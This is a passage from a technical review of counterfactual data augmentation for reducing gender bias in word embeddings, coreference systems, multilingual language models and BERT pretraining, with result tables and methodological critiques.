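Before CDA, the second system's signed average was +2.74 and its absolute average was 2.95, so nearly all of its bias favoured "he", even though the list includes nurses and secretaries. Much of what CDA removed from this system must therefore have been a general preference for male pronouns. After CDA alone, the signed average was +0.07 and the absolute average was 0.93, so the remaining biases went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. The first system, by contrast, strongly favoured "she" for nurses and flight attendants before CDA.

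To compute a language model's perplexity, one takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, averages these logarithms, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−mean of ln *p*(next word))

A perplexity of 83 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 83 equally likely words. CDA raised perplexity by less than one, whereas projection caused a huge increase. Some increase is expected, since the test text is ordinary Wikipedia, in which men and women do not appear equally often in every role.

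Naive swapping removed far more of the language model's bias than grammatical swapping, which leaves some gendered words unchanged and so preserves some of the imbalance. Naive swapping also had a slightly smaller effect on perplexity. This surprised the researchers, who attributed it to chance in a small dataset, where only about 7,600 of some 36,700 sentences contained a gendered word.

CDA also greatly limited the growth of bias during training. With naive swapping, the language model's bias rose briefly and then stayed close to zero.

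### When the right answer changes

Lu's group assumed that a properly made copy has the same correct coreference links as the original. This usually holds even when the copy is absurd. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of "she has hot flashes because of menopause", in which swapping turns "she" into "he". If "she" referred to an aunt in the previous sentence, "he" now refers to an uncle, so the link is still correct. A coreference system can learn from this without harm. But a language model learns to predict the words themselves, and each such copy makes it a little more likely to write that men go through menopause.

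The list of word pairs also causes errors. Lu's group paired "manager" with "manageress", "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", so the naive rule turns "She is the manager" into "He is the manageress". Six years later, *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues, 2024) used a list of 248 words that includes the same three pairs. More generally, *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) criticises dictionary-based swaps for producing ungrammatical text and for missing gendered words not in the dictionary.

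A better list would not settle when the answer ought to stay the same. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a general standard for decisions about people. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let *A* be the protected attribute, such as race, *X* the other observed facts, *U* the background factors that nobody observes, and *Ŷ* the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if

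P(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a′*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every possible prediction *y* and every other value *a′* of the attribute. To check this, one first infers the likely background factors from what is known about the person. One then sets the attribute to its new value and works out everything that would change as a result, including the prediction.

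The last step is the main difference from swapping words. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that uses the colour of a car to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively. If the insurer predicts from colour alone, it never uses race, but it unfairly overcharges members of that race, because the same person would have been less likely to choose a red car if they were of another race. In a simple linear model, the insurer can make the prediction fair by including race, which lets it separate the part of the preference for red that reflects aggression.

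A word swap does not change other words that depend on the one replaced. Garg and colleagues point out that the counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", which requires changing two words. However, replacing a word has a much clearer meaning than imagining a different world. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) observes that one must first choose which imagined worlds to consider, and Cheng and colleagues question what it means to suppose that the same person had a different race.

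Even a clean one-word swap can change the correct label. The classifier that Garg and colleagues started from gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Those two sentences should get the same label, but "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should not, because only the first is a common insult. CDA would copy the label "toxic" from the first to the second, or the label "harmless" from the second to the first.

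Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and suggest a rule of thumb for avoiding them. Most versions of a harmless comment about other groups will also be harmless, but a toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it mentions. They therefore tried a version of their penalty that applies only to harmless comments. A developer could restrict CDA in the same way, but would have to find an equivalent rule for each new task.

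For questions of fact, the answer sometimes depends on the group. The military draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a true sentence about it becomes false when the genders are swapped. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 give higher scores to models that ignore differences between groups. They then wrote 16,000 questions, only half of which call for a distinction between groups. Of the ten models they tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B did best on the established tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions.

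Instructions to be unbiased usually made the models worse at recognising real differences. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, after such an instruction, deny that either sex was. Wang's group tested instructions, not CDA, but CDA without exceptions also pushes a model towards denying real differences.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often have the relevant knowledge but default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out which differences matter and what follows from them. Having models identify the relevant differences before deciding improved results on four benchmarks with ten models. If this explanation is right, indiscriminate swapping would reinforce the default to equal treatment.

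### Testing with the same swap

Lu's group used the naive intervention to build both the test and some of the training data. The swapped copies make "he" and "she" interchangeable in front of an occupation, and the test measures how interchangeable they are. The researchers acknowledge that naive swapping should remove this kind of bias completely. Its advantage over grammatical swapping, 85% against 46%, is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method.

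The result still shows some generalisation, because the model learned from Wikipedia sentences and was tested on fragments of a few words. But a low score on this test does not rule out bias that shows up in other ways, such as the tone in which a model writes about women.

Srivastava and colleagues studied differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any single record, partly by capping the size of each adjustment. Uncommon associations call for larger adjustments, so the cap affects them more. The researchers fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 and compared the toxicity of what it wrote after prompts about men and about women. The gap was 0.016 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 0.052 and 0.087 after fine-tuning with differential privacy.

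They then applied naive swapping to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the training text. Swapping lowered bias with and without privacy, and the more text they swapped, the less bias privacy added. The correlation between these two was −0.97 for the balance of male and female words in the output, −0.71 for toxicity and −0.28 for sentiment. Each figure comes from only five levels of swapping, but the order makes sense because swapping directly balances male and female words in the corpus but affects sentiment only indirectly.

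Coreference research also offers some support. *Counter-GAP* (2023) used a separate set of sentences to test systems trained on a swapped copy of OntoNotes, and found less bias without a loss of performance. The choice of measure mattered here too, as the accuracy gap between male and female cases was easier to reduce than the study's other measure of bias.

A fixed set of matched pairs can also miss problems in sentences that are almost the same. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, studied classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive. Some had been trained to give the same verdict when a synonym replaced a word, such as "movie" for "film". The researchers made small, natural-sounding changes to the test sentences and then tried the synonyms again. For about 96% of the sentences, they found a nearby one in which a synonym did change the verdict, after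 altering 1.3 words on average. They recommend testing for bias in the same way, by averaging the effect of a swap over many variants of each sentence. Lu's group also averaged over templates, but used only four for the language model, and these differed only in "he" or "the man" and in capitalisation.

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for plain CDA in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. They fine-tuned two older models, BERT and GPT-2, on news commentary with swapped words and tested them on the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs benchmarks. The bias scores are the percentage of cases in which a model rates the stereotyped version as more likely, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it rates a meaningful phrase as more likely than a meaningless one.

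| Model | Training | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 60.0 | 58.0 | 79.9 |
| | Plain CDA | 58.6 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| | CDA with added context | 57.8 | 53.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2 | Original | 63.2 | 51.5 | 77.5 |
| | Plain CDA | 57.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| | CDA with added context | 56.1 | 50.8 | 75.3 |

On StereoSet, plain CDA removed only about a seventh of BERT's excess preference for stereotypes and under half of GPT-2's. It also lowered their language scores by 11 and 8 points, a far more noticeable loss than the change in perplexity that Lu's group found. Long training may explain part of the loss, since Parihar and colleagues report that bias scores settled only after 75 to 85 passes through the data.

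They attribute this to the swapped sentences being too unlike the models' original training text. They therefore had a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, and dropped the 30% of rewrites that the smaller model was most uncertain about. This recovered most of the lost language score, while the bias scores stayed about the same or improved slightly.

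## Swapping names and gender-marked words

Lu and colleagues left a gendered word alone if it referred to a named person, so that the swapped copy would not call Elizabeth "he". Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2019) argued that this leaves stereotypes about named people in place, and they swapped the names as well. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, extended the approach to languages such as Spanish, in which changing the gender of one noun means changing the words around it too.

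### Stereotypes about named people

Hall Maudslay's group give the example "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive". Lu's rule leaves "he" unchanged because it refers to Tom, so the original and the copy both describe a male executive.

The invented corpus from the previous section had 80 sentences about doctors with "he" and 20 with "she". Suppose 40 of the "he" sentences are about a named doctor. In the copy, those 40 keep "he", the other 40 change to "she", and the 20 "she" sentences change to "he". The augmented corpus then has 140 sentences with "he" and 60 with "she", whereas a full swap would give 100 of each.

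Hall Maudslay and colleagues warn that the rule could therefore strengthen a stereotype. In this example, the lead of "he" grows from 60 sentences to 80, but its share falls from 80% to 70%, so a model that learns proportions would still end up somewhat less biased. The share rises only if more "she" sentences than "he" sentences lack a name. If the text named 70 of the 80 male doctors, for instance, augmentation would give 170 sentences with "he" and 30 with "she", raising the share of "he" to 85%.

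### Pairing names and substituting documents

To swap names, each name must be paired with another. Hall Maudslay's group took the 2,500 most frequent first names for each gender from US Social Security application records, which list the person's gender.

The two names in a swapped pair should be about equally common. If the rare name Sybil replaced James throughout, it would mostly appear where James used to, and a model would learn to treat it as another male name. The two names should also be about equally specific to one gender. Both men and women are called Taylor, so if Taylor were paired with John, a man called Taylor would become a man called John.

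The researchers therefore represented each name as a point with two coordinates, how many people of its main gender have it and how many of the other gender do. They then used the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for matching problems, to pair the names one-to-one with the smallest total distance between partners. Some names, such as Rose and Mark, are also ordinary words, so the researchers used software that recognises names in context to tell when they were used as names.

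When names are swapped too, the pronouns that refer to them no longer need to stay unchanged. Hall Maudslay and colleagues call this name swapping the Names Intervention.

Their other change is counterfactual data substitution (CDS), which swaps the words in each document in place with a probability of one half, instead of adding a swapped copy of every document. The corpus stays the same size, and in a large corpus the two genders are roughly balanced. They make the choice once per document because choosing for each sentence could change a person's gender halfway through a story.

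The researchers avoided copies because a doubled corpus has odd statistics. Almost every word occurs an even number of times, and hardly any occurs just once, as many words in natural text do. The vocabulary is also too small for the length of the text. They suspected that this could distort word embeddings, but *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* points out that they did not test the assumption directly. In their tests of word associations, substitution did better than augmentation in 80% of the comparisons they counted, though many of the differences were not significant. Substitution was also clearly faster, since training time grows with corpus size.

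Substitution does not solve the problem with Tom. If Lu's rule still protects named people, CDS would change the split from 80 and 20 sentences to about 70 and 30, the same ratio as 140 to 60. Only swapping the names brings the corpus to an even split.

### Direct and indirect bias

An embedding has direct bias if, for example, "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he". It has indirect bias if two words that aren't explicitly gendered, such as "football" and "business", are associated because both tend to occur with male words. Gonen and Goldberg showed that stereotyped words still cluster together after projection debiasing. Projection changes how words relate to "he" and "she" but leaves most of the distances between other words largely unchanged.

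Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words with a strong gender lean and used it to predict the original lean of 4,000 others from their debiased vectors. It was right for 89%, compared with 98% before projection. For GN-GloVe, which confines gender to one component, it was right for 96.5%, compared with 98.7% for ordinary GloVe embeddings trained on the same corpus.

Hall Maudslay's group adapted both tests. They trained embeddings on Gigaword, a large collection of newspaper text, and on Wikipedia, and compared eight treatments with no treatment. For the first test, they took the 1,000 most gendered words in each untreated embedding, sorted them into two clusters and measured the clusters' purity. Purity is 1 if the clusters perfectly separate male-leaning from female-leaning words, and 0 if they are unrelated to gender. Without treatment it was almost exactly 1. CDS with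 names reduced it by 58% on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. The 49% reduction in the paper's abstract is the average of these two reductions.

These percentages make the change look larger than it is, because purity falls steeply when even a few words are in the wrong cluster. If the mistakes are evenly divided between the clusters, a purity of 0.609 means that about 92% of the words are still grouped with others of their original lean, and 0.420 means about 86%, compared with 50% by chance. Similarly, the classifier still recovered the original lean of 88.9% of the words on Wikipedia.

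Names made a difference, but the longer word list doesn't explain the result. When the researchers added the same 5,000 names to projection, as extra pairs to equalise, purity fell by only 11% on Gigaword and 1% on Wikipedia. It seems to matter that swapping changes the contexts from which the embedding learns every word, including those not on the list.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues do not think purity should fall to zero. People associate both engineers and cars with men, but the words "engineer" and "car" are also related in ways that have nothing to do with gender, so separating them would damage the embedding.

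For direct bias, they used a word-association test. It measures, for example, whether mathematical words lie closer to male words than artistic words do. A score of 0 means no difference, and a positive score means that the association follows the stereotype. These are some of the scores on Gigaword:

| Treatment | Maths and art | Science and art | Career and family |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
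| Naive CDA | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| Grammatical CDS | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| CDS with names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.45 |
| Projection | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Projection with names | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Swapping names as well as gender-marked words worked better than the other forms of swapping, and on Gigaword it left no significant association of maths or science with men. It had less effect on Wikipedia, where the maths score fell only from 1.64 to 1.05 and the science score from 1.51 to 1.37.

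The association of men with careers and women with families stayed significant after every treatment except projection with names, for which the Wikipedia result was borderline. This is surprising because the test represents the genders by first names, such as John and Amy, which the Names Intervention swaps. The association may persist because swapping makes each name resemble the name it is paired with, and the names in the test need not be paired with each other. The best treatment depends on the measure. Projection with names did best on the career test and on Wikipedia's direct associations, but it barely affected the clusters.

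These tests examine embeddings rather than decisions. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* compares swapping with and without names in two classifiers. One used a short biography to predict whether someone worked in a mostly male or mostly female occupation, and the other predicted whether a comment was toxic. The paper measures bias as the difference in recall between texts about men and texts about women.

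| Training text | Occupation | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.105 | 0.940 |
| Swapped without names | 0.065 | 0.047 |
| Swapped with names | 0.045 | 0.021 |

Swapping names helped in both tasks. The researchers had deliberately selected the data to link gender more closely with the labels, so the original gaps, especially the huge one for toxicity, are weak evidence of how large the gaps would be with ordinary data.

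### When other words must agree

English has few words that change with a person's gender. In Spanish, "the German engineer is very skilled" is "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" if the engineer is a man and "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta" if she is a woman. Swapping only the word for "engineer" would produce "El ingeniera alemán es muy experto", which is ungrammatical. The rules also differ between languages. Hebrew verbs, unlike Spanish verbs, change with the subject's gender.

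Zmigrod and colleagues had no collection of paired sentences from which a model could learn the conversion. They broke the task into four steps that existing resources could support. The table follows the sentence through them:

| Word | Dictionary form | Original gender | New gender | New word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El | el | masculine | feminine | La |
| ingeniero | ingeniero | masculine | feminine | ingeniera |
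| alemán | alemán | masculine | feminine | alemana |
| es | ser | none | none | es |
| muy | muy | none | none | muy |
| experto | experto | masculine | feminine | experta |

Software first identifies each word's dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical tags, such as "masculine" and "singular", and draws a tree of the links between words. In this tree, "alemán" depends on "ingeniero" because it describes the engineer.

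The second step, the intervention, changes the tag of one noun, here "ingeniero", from masculine to feminine. The researchers applied it only to nouns for people, since the grammatical gender of words like "table" or "house" has nothing to do with stereotypes.

In the third step, a statistical model infers which other tags have to change. It is a Markov random field, which scores a whole set of tags by multiplying smaller scores for single words and for linked pairs. If *m* is the set of tags, its probability is

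P(*m*) ∝ product of *φ*(*m*<sub>*i*</sub>) × *ψ*(*m*<sub>*i*</sub>, *m*<sub>*j*</sub>) over all links between words *i* and *j*

The factor *ψ* is high if the tags of two linked words are compatible. The model learns it from sentences annotated by linguists, and it depends on the words' parts of speech and the type of link, but not on the words themselves. The factor *φ* discourages needless changes. It equals a constant *α*, greater than 1, if a word keeps its old tag, and 1 otherwise. Zmigrod's group set *α* to about 2.7.

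Suppose, using invented values, that *ψ* is 10 for an adjective that agrees with its noun and 1 for one that does not. Once "ingeniera" is feminine, leaving "alemán" masculine scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7, and making it feminine scores 1 × 10 = 10. If the model considered only this link, it would change the adjective with probability 10/12.7, or about 79%. In practice, it chooses the best set of tags for the whole sentence at once, and it can find that set exactly because the links form a tree without loops.

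The last step is reinflection, in which another model produces each word from its dictionary form and new tags. For example, it turns "experto" into "experta" when given a feminine singular tag. In separate tests, this model was right for 98% of words in Spanish and Italian, 95% in Hebrew and 93% in French.

### How well the conversion works

Zmigrod and colleagues tested their method against 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. The method produced the right form for 90% of the words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. These figures include the many words that needed no change, and a few hand-written rules scored 86% and 84%.

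Precision and recall for the changed tags are more informative. In Spanish, 93% of the changes the model made were correct, but it found only 74% of those it should have made. In Hebrew, the figures were 87% and 62%. The hand-written rules were slightly more precise but found only 51% of the needed changes in Spanish and 40% in Hebrew.

Many of the missed words were in phrases like "an engineer and a writer". Two nouns joined by "and" can differ in gender, and the model cannot detect when both refer to one person. The researchers left out coreference because it would have added loops to the tree and made the calculation inexact.

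They then applied the method to a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages: Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. They trained a small language model on the original text, another on text augmented by plain word swapping, and a third on text augmented by their method. To measure stereotyping, they compared the log-probabilities of phrases such as "El ingeniero bueno" and "La ingeniera buena", meaning "the good engineer". To measure grammaticality, they compared correct phrases with incorrect ones such as "El ingeniera bueno". The paper lists the log-probabilities for the Spanish engineer, from which one can calculate both measures:

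| Adjective | Measure | Original | Plain swap | Swap with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Stereotyping | 3.71 | 3.85 | 1.96 |
| | Grammaticality | 3.24 | 0.21 | 4.05 |
| Smart | Stereotyping | 2.95 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| | Grammaticality | 2.74 | 0.16 | 3.36 |
| Beautiful | Stereotyping | 2.47 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| | Grammaticality | 3.07 | 0.21 | 3.81 |

A stereotyping score of zero would mean that the model finds the male and the female engineer equally likely. For grammaticality, higher is better. (The paper prints 6.2 as the stereotyping score for "good" after plain swapping, but its own log-probabilities give 3.85.)

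For two of these adjectives, plain swapping reduced the preference for a male engineer slightly more than the new method did. But it removed nearly all of the model's sensitivity to gender agreement. After training on the swapped text, the model assigned a higher probability to "El ingeniera bueno" than to the correct "El ingeniero bueno". This is expected, because swapping changed the gender of thousands of nouns but not of their articles. Training on the new method's text made the model more sensitive to agreement than training on the original text did.

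Across the four languages, the new method reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average. The factor was 5.0 in Spanish but only 1.2 in Italian. Plain swapping reduced stereotyping in only some of the languages.

The abstract states that the method does not sacrifice grammaticality, but the results are more mixed. In Spanish, French and Italian, the new method preserved grammar better than plain swapping, and in some cases improved on the original. Hebrew was the exception, which is unsurprising given how many changes the model missed there. As with Lu's tests, the test phrases also closely resemble the edit. They show whether the model accepts a phrase about a female engineer, but not how it would treat one in a longer text.

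Deciding which nouns refer to people is also difficult. "Alemán" can mean a German man or the German language, and the method cannot distinguish them without further annotation. Changing the word to its feminine form when it means the language would introduce a reference to a woman that has no counterpart in the original text.

### Later work outside English

Translation makes the problem harder because each training example pairs a sentence with its translation, and both have to change. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) describes a procedure for this. In the English sentence, only the pronoun needs replacing. In the Spanish, French or Italian sentence, the procedure marks the noun that refers to the person and uses the model of Zmigrod and colleagues to change everything that must agree with it.

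*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) reports an experiment on language models for Maltese, another language with gender agreement, that instead relied on a word list. The swap altered 17.4% of the sentences, too many to correct by hand, and left grammatical errors in some of them.

Another approach is to swap words only in English text and hope that the reduction in bias carries over to a multilingual model's other languages. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) tests this by fine-tuning on swapped English data and measuring bias in English and four other languages. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning a multilingual version of BERT on English data increased bias in French and German.

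### Swaps that make no sense

Swapping gendered words can also produce ungrammatical or nonsensical text in English. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* gives examples from the word list that Hall Maudslay's group used. Amy, who had a Bachelor of Science, became Frank, who "received his Spinster of Science", and another person's "Masters of Architecture" became "Mistresses of Architecture". The list lacked "himself" and "herself", so a man in the swapped text could be "teaching herself" to program. In a sentence about a child called Mark, the swap changed "he" to "she" but kept the name.

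Context can settle some of these cases, since "bachelor" before "of Science" always refers to a degree. Others have no good solution. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no male counterparts, so swapping the pronouns around them produces nonsense like the man with menopause in the previous section. They also object to pairing "manager" with "manageress". "Manager" is now neutral, and replacing it with "manageress" whenever the manager is a woman teaches the model that a manager is a man.

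Such errors may be fairly rare in English. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) checked 500 sentences from a dictionary-based swap and found that 22 (4.4%) were wrong. Most had mismatched names and pronouns. For example, one sentence called the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia "she". Pairing names would prevent many of these errors, though a list of common American names is unlikely to include Onelki.

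A more recent remedy is to have a language model check the swaps. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for English that covers gender, religion and age. It skips sentences that contain a year or certain political and historical keywords, because swapping words in them would falsify the facts. For 80% of the substitutions in the remaining sentences, a language model picks the replacement word that best fits the context. The procedure picks the rest at random for variety. A language model then checks the result for grammatical and factual errors. Reviewers of the word list also removed "manageress" as archaic and "manager" as ambiguous.

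The procedure estimates how many sentences have to change for the groups to occur equally often, rather than simply swapping half the text. In the sample of web pages, news and Wikipedia that Görge and colleagues used, about 72% of the gendered words on their list were male. The procedure leaves personal names off its lists and replaces single sentences instead of whole documents, so someone's gender can change from one sentence to the next.

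Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the treated text, but the models did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks. The full treatment also removed strongly stereotyped sentences, so this result does not isolate the effect of swapping.

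## Swapped text in the pretraining of BERT

The coreference experiments of 2018 swapped gender in the training data for a single task. By 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model for each task. A popular choice was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which learns by predicting hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. If swapping worked during pretraining, developers could apply it once and use the resulting model for every task. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this. Swapping weakened gender stereotypes in two later tasks but not in a third, which used real biographies.

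The main model, BERT Large, has 334 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Its small size makes the experiments less informative about current systems, but also made repeating pretraining from scratch affordable, which researchers can rarely do with a large model.

### Four measures

Webster's group measured stereotypes in three tasks and in BERT's own predictions. For coreference, they left BERT unchanged and trained a small network on top of it with OntoNotes. They ran the combined model on the Winogender sentences and recorded how readily it linked "she" to each occupation. They then correlated this tendency with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. The correlation is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if one rises linearly with the other. It doesn't depend on the size of the preferences, so a model with tiny but perfectly stereotyped preferences would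 score 1.

The second task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The researchers compared "A man is walking" with "A nurse is walking", and then "A woman is walking" with the same sentence about the nurse. They did this for 276 sentences and a list of occupations, and correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in the occupation.

The model reads a biography from Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of texts from the web, and names the person's profession. For each profession, the gap is the percentage of women the model classifies correctly minus the percentage of men. The measure is the slope of this gap against the share of women in the profession. A slope of 0.3 means that when the share of women is ten percentage points higher, the gap is about three points more favourable to women.

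The last measure, DisCo, needs no fine-tuning. BERT fills the gap in sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college", and the researchers record its three most likely words. A statistical test identifies words that BERT supplies more often for one gender, and the score is the average number of such words per sentence template. One version uses first names and another uses nouns such as "the poetess". When the researchers grouped the names and nouns at random instead of by gender, the score never exceeded 0.1.

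### Swapping compared with dropout

Dropout is a standard way to stop a model from memorising its training data. Each training step sets a random fraction of the network's internal values to zero, so the model can't depend too heavily on any one of them. BERT normally drops 10% of the values in two places, including its attention weights, which determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words in the text. Webster and colleagues suspected that dropping more of the attention weights would also weaken associations such as the one between "nurse" and "she".

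They took the public BERT Large and trained it for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia, dropping 15% of the attention weights and 20% of the other values. They chose the rates that gave the lowest correlations of all the combinations tried, so the results for dropout are probably slightly too favourable.

For counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), they swapped the gendered words in Wikipedia sentences using a list from Zhao's group, then trained BERT Large from scratch for a million steps on both the original and swapped sentences. They had also tried further training an existing model on the swapped sentences alone. This changed the bias measures more but sometimes overcorrected, leaving the model with the opposite stereotype.

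In this table, the ± figures are standard deviations over five repetitions of the fine-tuning:

| Measure | Original | More dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference correlation | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.25 ± 0.08 |
| Similarity correlation | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.21 |
| Biography slope | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
| DisCo, nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
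| Coreference F1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Similarity performance | 0.89 | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Biography accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

CDA almost eliminated the average correlation in the similarity task and lowered performance by at most one point. However, with a spread of 0.21, some repetitions still had a clear correlation in either direction. Dropout reduced bias in coreference more than CDA did, but lowered F1 by five points. It also made results on the similarity task unstable, and average performance there fell by seven points, although Webster's group did not consider this a significant loss.

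The three measures that improved under CDA all use words like "she", "man" and "poetess", the kind of words the swap exchanges. The swap did not exchange names, and DisCo's score for names hardly changed. Dropout needs no word list, and it reduced both scores.

Neither treatment improved the biography slope. Webster and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the dataset's automatic labels contain errors. They also point out that a model that ignores gender would not necessarily have a slope of zero. If biographies describe male and female surgeons differently, a model may have to know about the difference to recognise both equally well. The slope may also have failed to improve because the biographies still contained names and pronouns, so the model could relearn the stereotypes from them during fine-tuning.

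The results for ALBERT, a more compact variant of BERT, were similar. CDA reduced the coreference correlation from 0.50 to 0.12 and the similarity correlation from 0.64 to 0.20, but the biography slope rose from 0.36 to 0.38 and the DisCo score for names from 3.1 to 3.7.

### Words outside the list

No list will contain every word that signals gender, so Webster's group tested whether the effect of swapping spreads to words left off the list. They replaced only names beginning with A to M. The replacement name had the same gender as the original, the opposite gender or a random one. They trained the public model on both the original and the altered sentences for 100,000 steps, then measured DisCo separately for names beginning with A to M, names beginning with N to Z, and gendered nouns.

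| Replacement name | Names A–M | Names N–Z | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Same gender | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Opposite gender | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Random gender | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

With random replacements, the score also fell a little for the names and nouns that the researchers had not changed. They suggest that random replacement weakens the association between a context and gender itself, rather than between a context and particular names.

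The other rows make this explanation less convincing. Adding opposite-gender copies should give each context as many male as female names. If half of the random replacements keep the original gender, about three quarters of the names in each context still have it. Opposite-gender replacement should therefore have worked best, but it did about as well as same-gender replacement, which leaves the gender balance unchanged. The table also reports only one score for each treatment, so the small improvements outside the list could be due to chance.

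### Does the bias return in fine-tuning?

A treated model may relearn the stereotype from the data for a later task. Webster and colleagues tracked the similarity correlation in the three versions of BERT Large during fine-tuning. It rose in the original model, but rose less or stayed at zero in the treated models.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with some of BERT's 24 layers frozen. The treated models had lower correlations than the original, and CDA did better than dropout. CDA preserved performance even when nearly every layer was frozen, but the dropout model did worse. This suggests that dropout had removed some useful information.

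These tests used only the similarity task. The coreference measure provides little evidence about relearning, because BERT did not change while the small network on top learned the task. The biography task did involve fine-tuning all of BERT, and CDA brought no improvement there. Whether a treated model relearns a stereotype may therefore depend on how strongly the new data supports it.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

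Webster's group repeated the fine-tuning five times but trained only one BERT Large on the swapped text. Pretraining also involves chance, because a model starts with random internal numbers and sees its training text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of the smaller BERT Base with the same data and settings but different seeds.

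They trained each copy for another 50,000 steps on gender-swapped text. They also trained 25 new models on such text from scratch, for two million steps each. They tested the models with Winogender and the same coreference correlation that Webster's group used.

| Comparison | Correlation before | Correlation after | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swapping and 50,000 extra steps | 0.423 | 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |
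| 50,000 extra steps and training from scratch | 0.256 | 0.192 | −0.064 | 0.132 |

In the second row, "before" means the models with extra steps and "after" means those trained from scratch. The extra steps clearly reduced the correlation, by 38% on average. Training from scratch reduced it further, but that additional reduction could easily be chance. The extra steps also take much less compute than training from scratch, since they amount to only 2.5% of the original training. Accuracy on Winogender hardly changed, from 62.6% to 62.3%, so the models relied less on the stereotype without getting more answers right.

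To calculate the p-values, Sellam and colleagues used a procedure they call the Multi-Bootstrap. If *L*(*s*) is the score of the model with seed *s*, the estimate for a training method is the average over its *n* seeds:

estimate = (*L*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *L*(*s*<sub>*n*</sub>)) / *n*

The procedure randomly draws 25 seeds with replacement from the 25 available. It does the same with Winogender's 60 occupations, recalculates the difference between the two methods, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the supposed improvement makes the result worse.

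In the first comparison, each treated model is paired with an untreated model that has the same seed, and the procedure samples the two together. A seed that happens to produce a strong stereotype therefore affects both models, and its effect largely cancels out. The models trained from scratch cannot be paired this way, so the second comparison is less precise.

Both sources of chance matter. The p-value for training from scratch was 0.005 when the researchers resampled only the seeds and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. The first figure alone would have made a doubtful result look solid, because it reflects only how the method would perform with new seeds on the same 60 occupations.

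### Why one checkpoint can mislead

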